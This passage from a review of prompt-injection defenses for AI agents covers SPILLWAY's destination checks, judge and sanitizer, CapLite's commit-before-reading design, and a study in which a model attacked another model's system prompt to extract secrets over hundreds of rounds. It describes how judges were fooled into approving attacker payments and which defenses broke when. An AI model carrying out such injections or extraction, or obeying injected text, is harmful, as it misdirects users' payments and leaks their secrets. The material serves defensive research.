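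A system can also let an ordinary agent do the planning and check only the destination of each action. *SPILLWAY*, published in November 2026, does this using the labeled fields in which tools return data. An email program, for example, returns the sender's address in one field and the message in another. SPILLWAY accepts addresses and account numbers from the user's request or the fields meant for them, but not from free text. The agent can therefore reply to an email's sender, but it normally can't write to an address that appears only in the message.

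This rule would also block a user from sending a report to an address in some meeting notes. A few fixed exceptions cover common cases, and SPILLWAY can refer other refused actions to a second model, the judge, which considers whether the user's request implies the recipient and the content. But the judge can be fooled. In one test, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the judge approved a transfer to the attacker's account.

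SPILLWAY's sanitizer replaces most of the suspicious text it finds with a marker and stores a copy of what it removed. The judge can't approve a refused destination that appears in that copy. The sanitizer can miss an instruction or leave pieces that the model reads as an instruction, but the agent's next action must still pass the destination check.

The researchers tested SPILLWAY on AgentDojo with three models. None of 2,847 attacks redirected an action to the attacker's destination. When there was no attack, the agents completed 52.2% of tasks with SPILLWAY and 54.0% without it. Under attack, they completed 47.4% with SPILLWAY and 41.7% without it.

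In a separate test with Qwen3-8B, the destination check stopped every attack even without the sanitizer. Adding the sanitizer raised the completion rate under attack by about 10 points in two of the four groups of tasks, because a model that never read the injection was more likely to continue with the user's request.

These results cover only where the agent's actions go, so false information in a message to the right person doesn't count as a successful attack, and neither does injected text in the agent's answer. The main test also used a single attack template, which one of the sanitizer's rules matches directly. The test without the sanitizer makes this less of a concern for the security result.

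The researchers tested SPILLWAY by replaying attacks that others had developed against different systems, without adapting them. Attacks from a model trained to write injections succeeded 0.6% of the time against SPILLWAY and 56.8% of the time against undefended agents. An attacker who can experiment with SPILLWAY's exceptions and its judge might do better.

The guarantee also assumes that the attacker can write only free text, but anyone can put an address in the sender field by sending an email. SPILLWAY stopped all 126 attacks of this kind, but only one of them worked on the undefended agent, so this is weak evidence. All three main models were small or fairly old, and the researchers didn't run CaMeL for comparison.

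Xu and colleagues' own design, CapLite, is stricter. The agent commits to every message, payment or deletion before it reads outside data, and the user's request must state the recipient, amount or object. Bob's address appears only in the email, so CapLite would ask the user to confirm it. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded, but CapLite completed only 28.1% of tasks when there was no attack. Some tasks failed because nobody answered its questions in the tests, but more failed because the small models left a necessary action out of the plan.

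### Checking answers for known secrets

Ordinary code can also check a model's output before anyone receives it. In April 2026, Deep, Emmons and colleagues tested this in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They put three secrets, including a database access code, in the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A second copy of the model tried to extract them, making ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds. It revised its most successful attempts and also tried new approaches.

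The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1, with 0.3 for each secret and smaller amounts for other text from the system prompt. The table shows how long each defense lasted before an answer scored at least 0.9.

| Defense | Round in which it broke |
|---|---|
| Filter on the user's messages | 39 |
| Rules against revealing secrets | 49 |
| Tags around the user's text | 84 |
| Priority for the system prompt over the user | 247 |
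| Security rules before and after the other instructions | 277 |
| Filter on the model's answers | Not in 500 rounds |
| All of these together | Not in 500 rounds |

The filter on the user's messages failed first, even though it combined fixed patterns with a language model that looked for attacks. The filter on answers blocked any answer that contained text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues ran this filter three times alone and three times with the other defenses, and nothing leaked. They report a total of 15,000 attacks, but six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000.

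Their results are good evidence that short tests can mislead. After 25 rounds, none of the defenses that later broke had scored above 0.7. Combining defenses helped more than the table shows. When the researchers removed only the answer filter from the full set of defenses, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but no answer scored more than 0.1, which is too low for an answer containing a complete secret.

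The answer filter's perfect score shows that it reliably blocked exact copies of text from the system prompt, but the attacker may still have learned something. The scoring program also searched for text from that prompt, so neither program would have detected a secret that the model revealed in encoded form or spelled out letter by letter. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this.

The study also covers only secrets in a system prompt, not agents that send messages or make payments. Deep and colleagues work at or with Swept AI, which sells security testing, and their paper recommends the company. But their finding that the other defenses are weak is consistent with what Nasr and colleagues found.

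The researchers also recommend keeping passwords and access codes out of the prompt, which is safer than any filter. The developer stores the secret in a separate program that the model can call to perform a particular operation. An attacker may still trick the model into requesting that operation, but the model can't reveal, in plain text or encoded form, a password it has never received.
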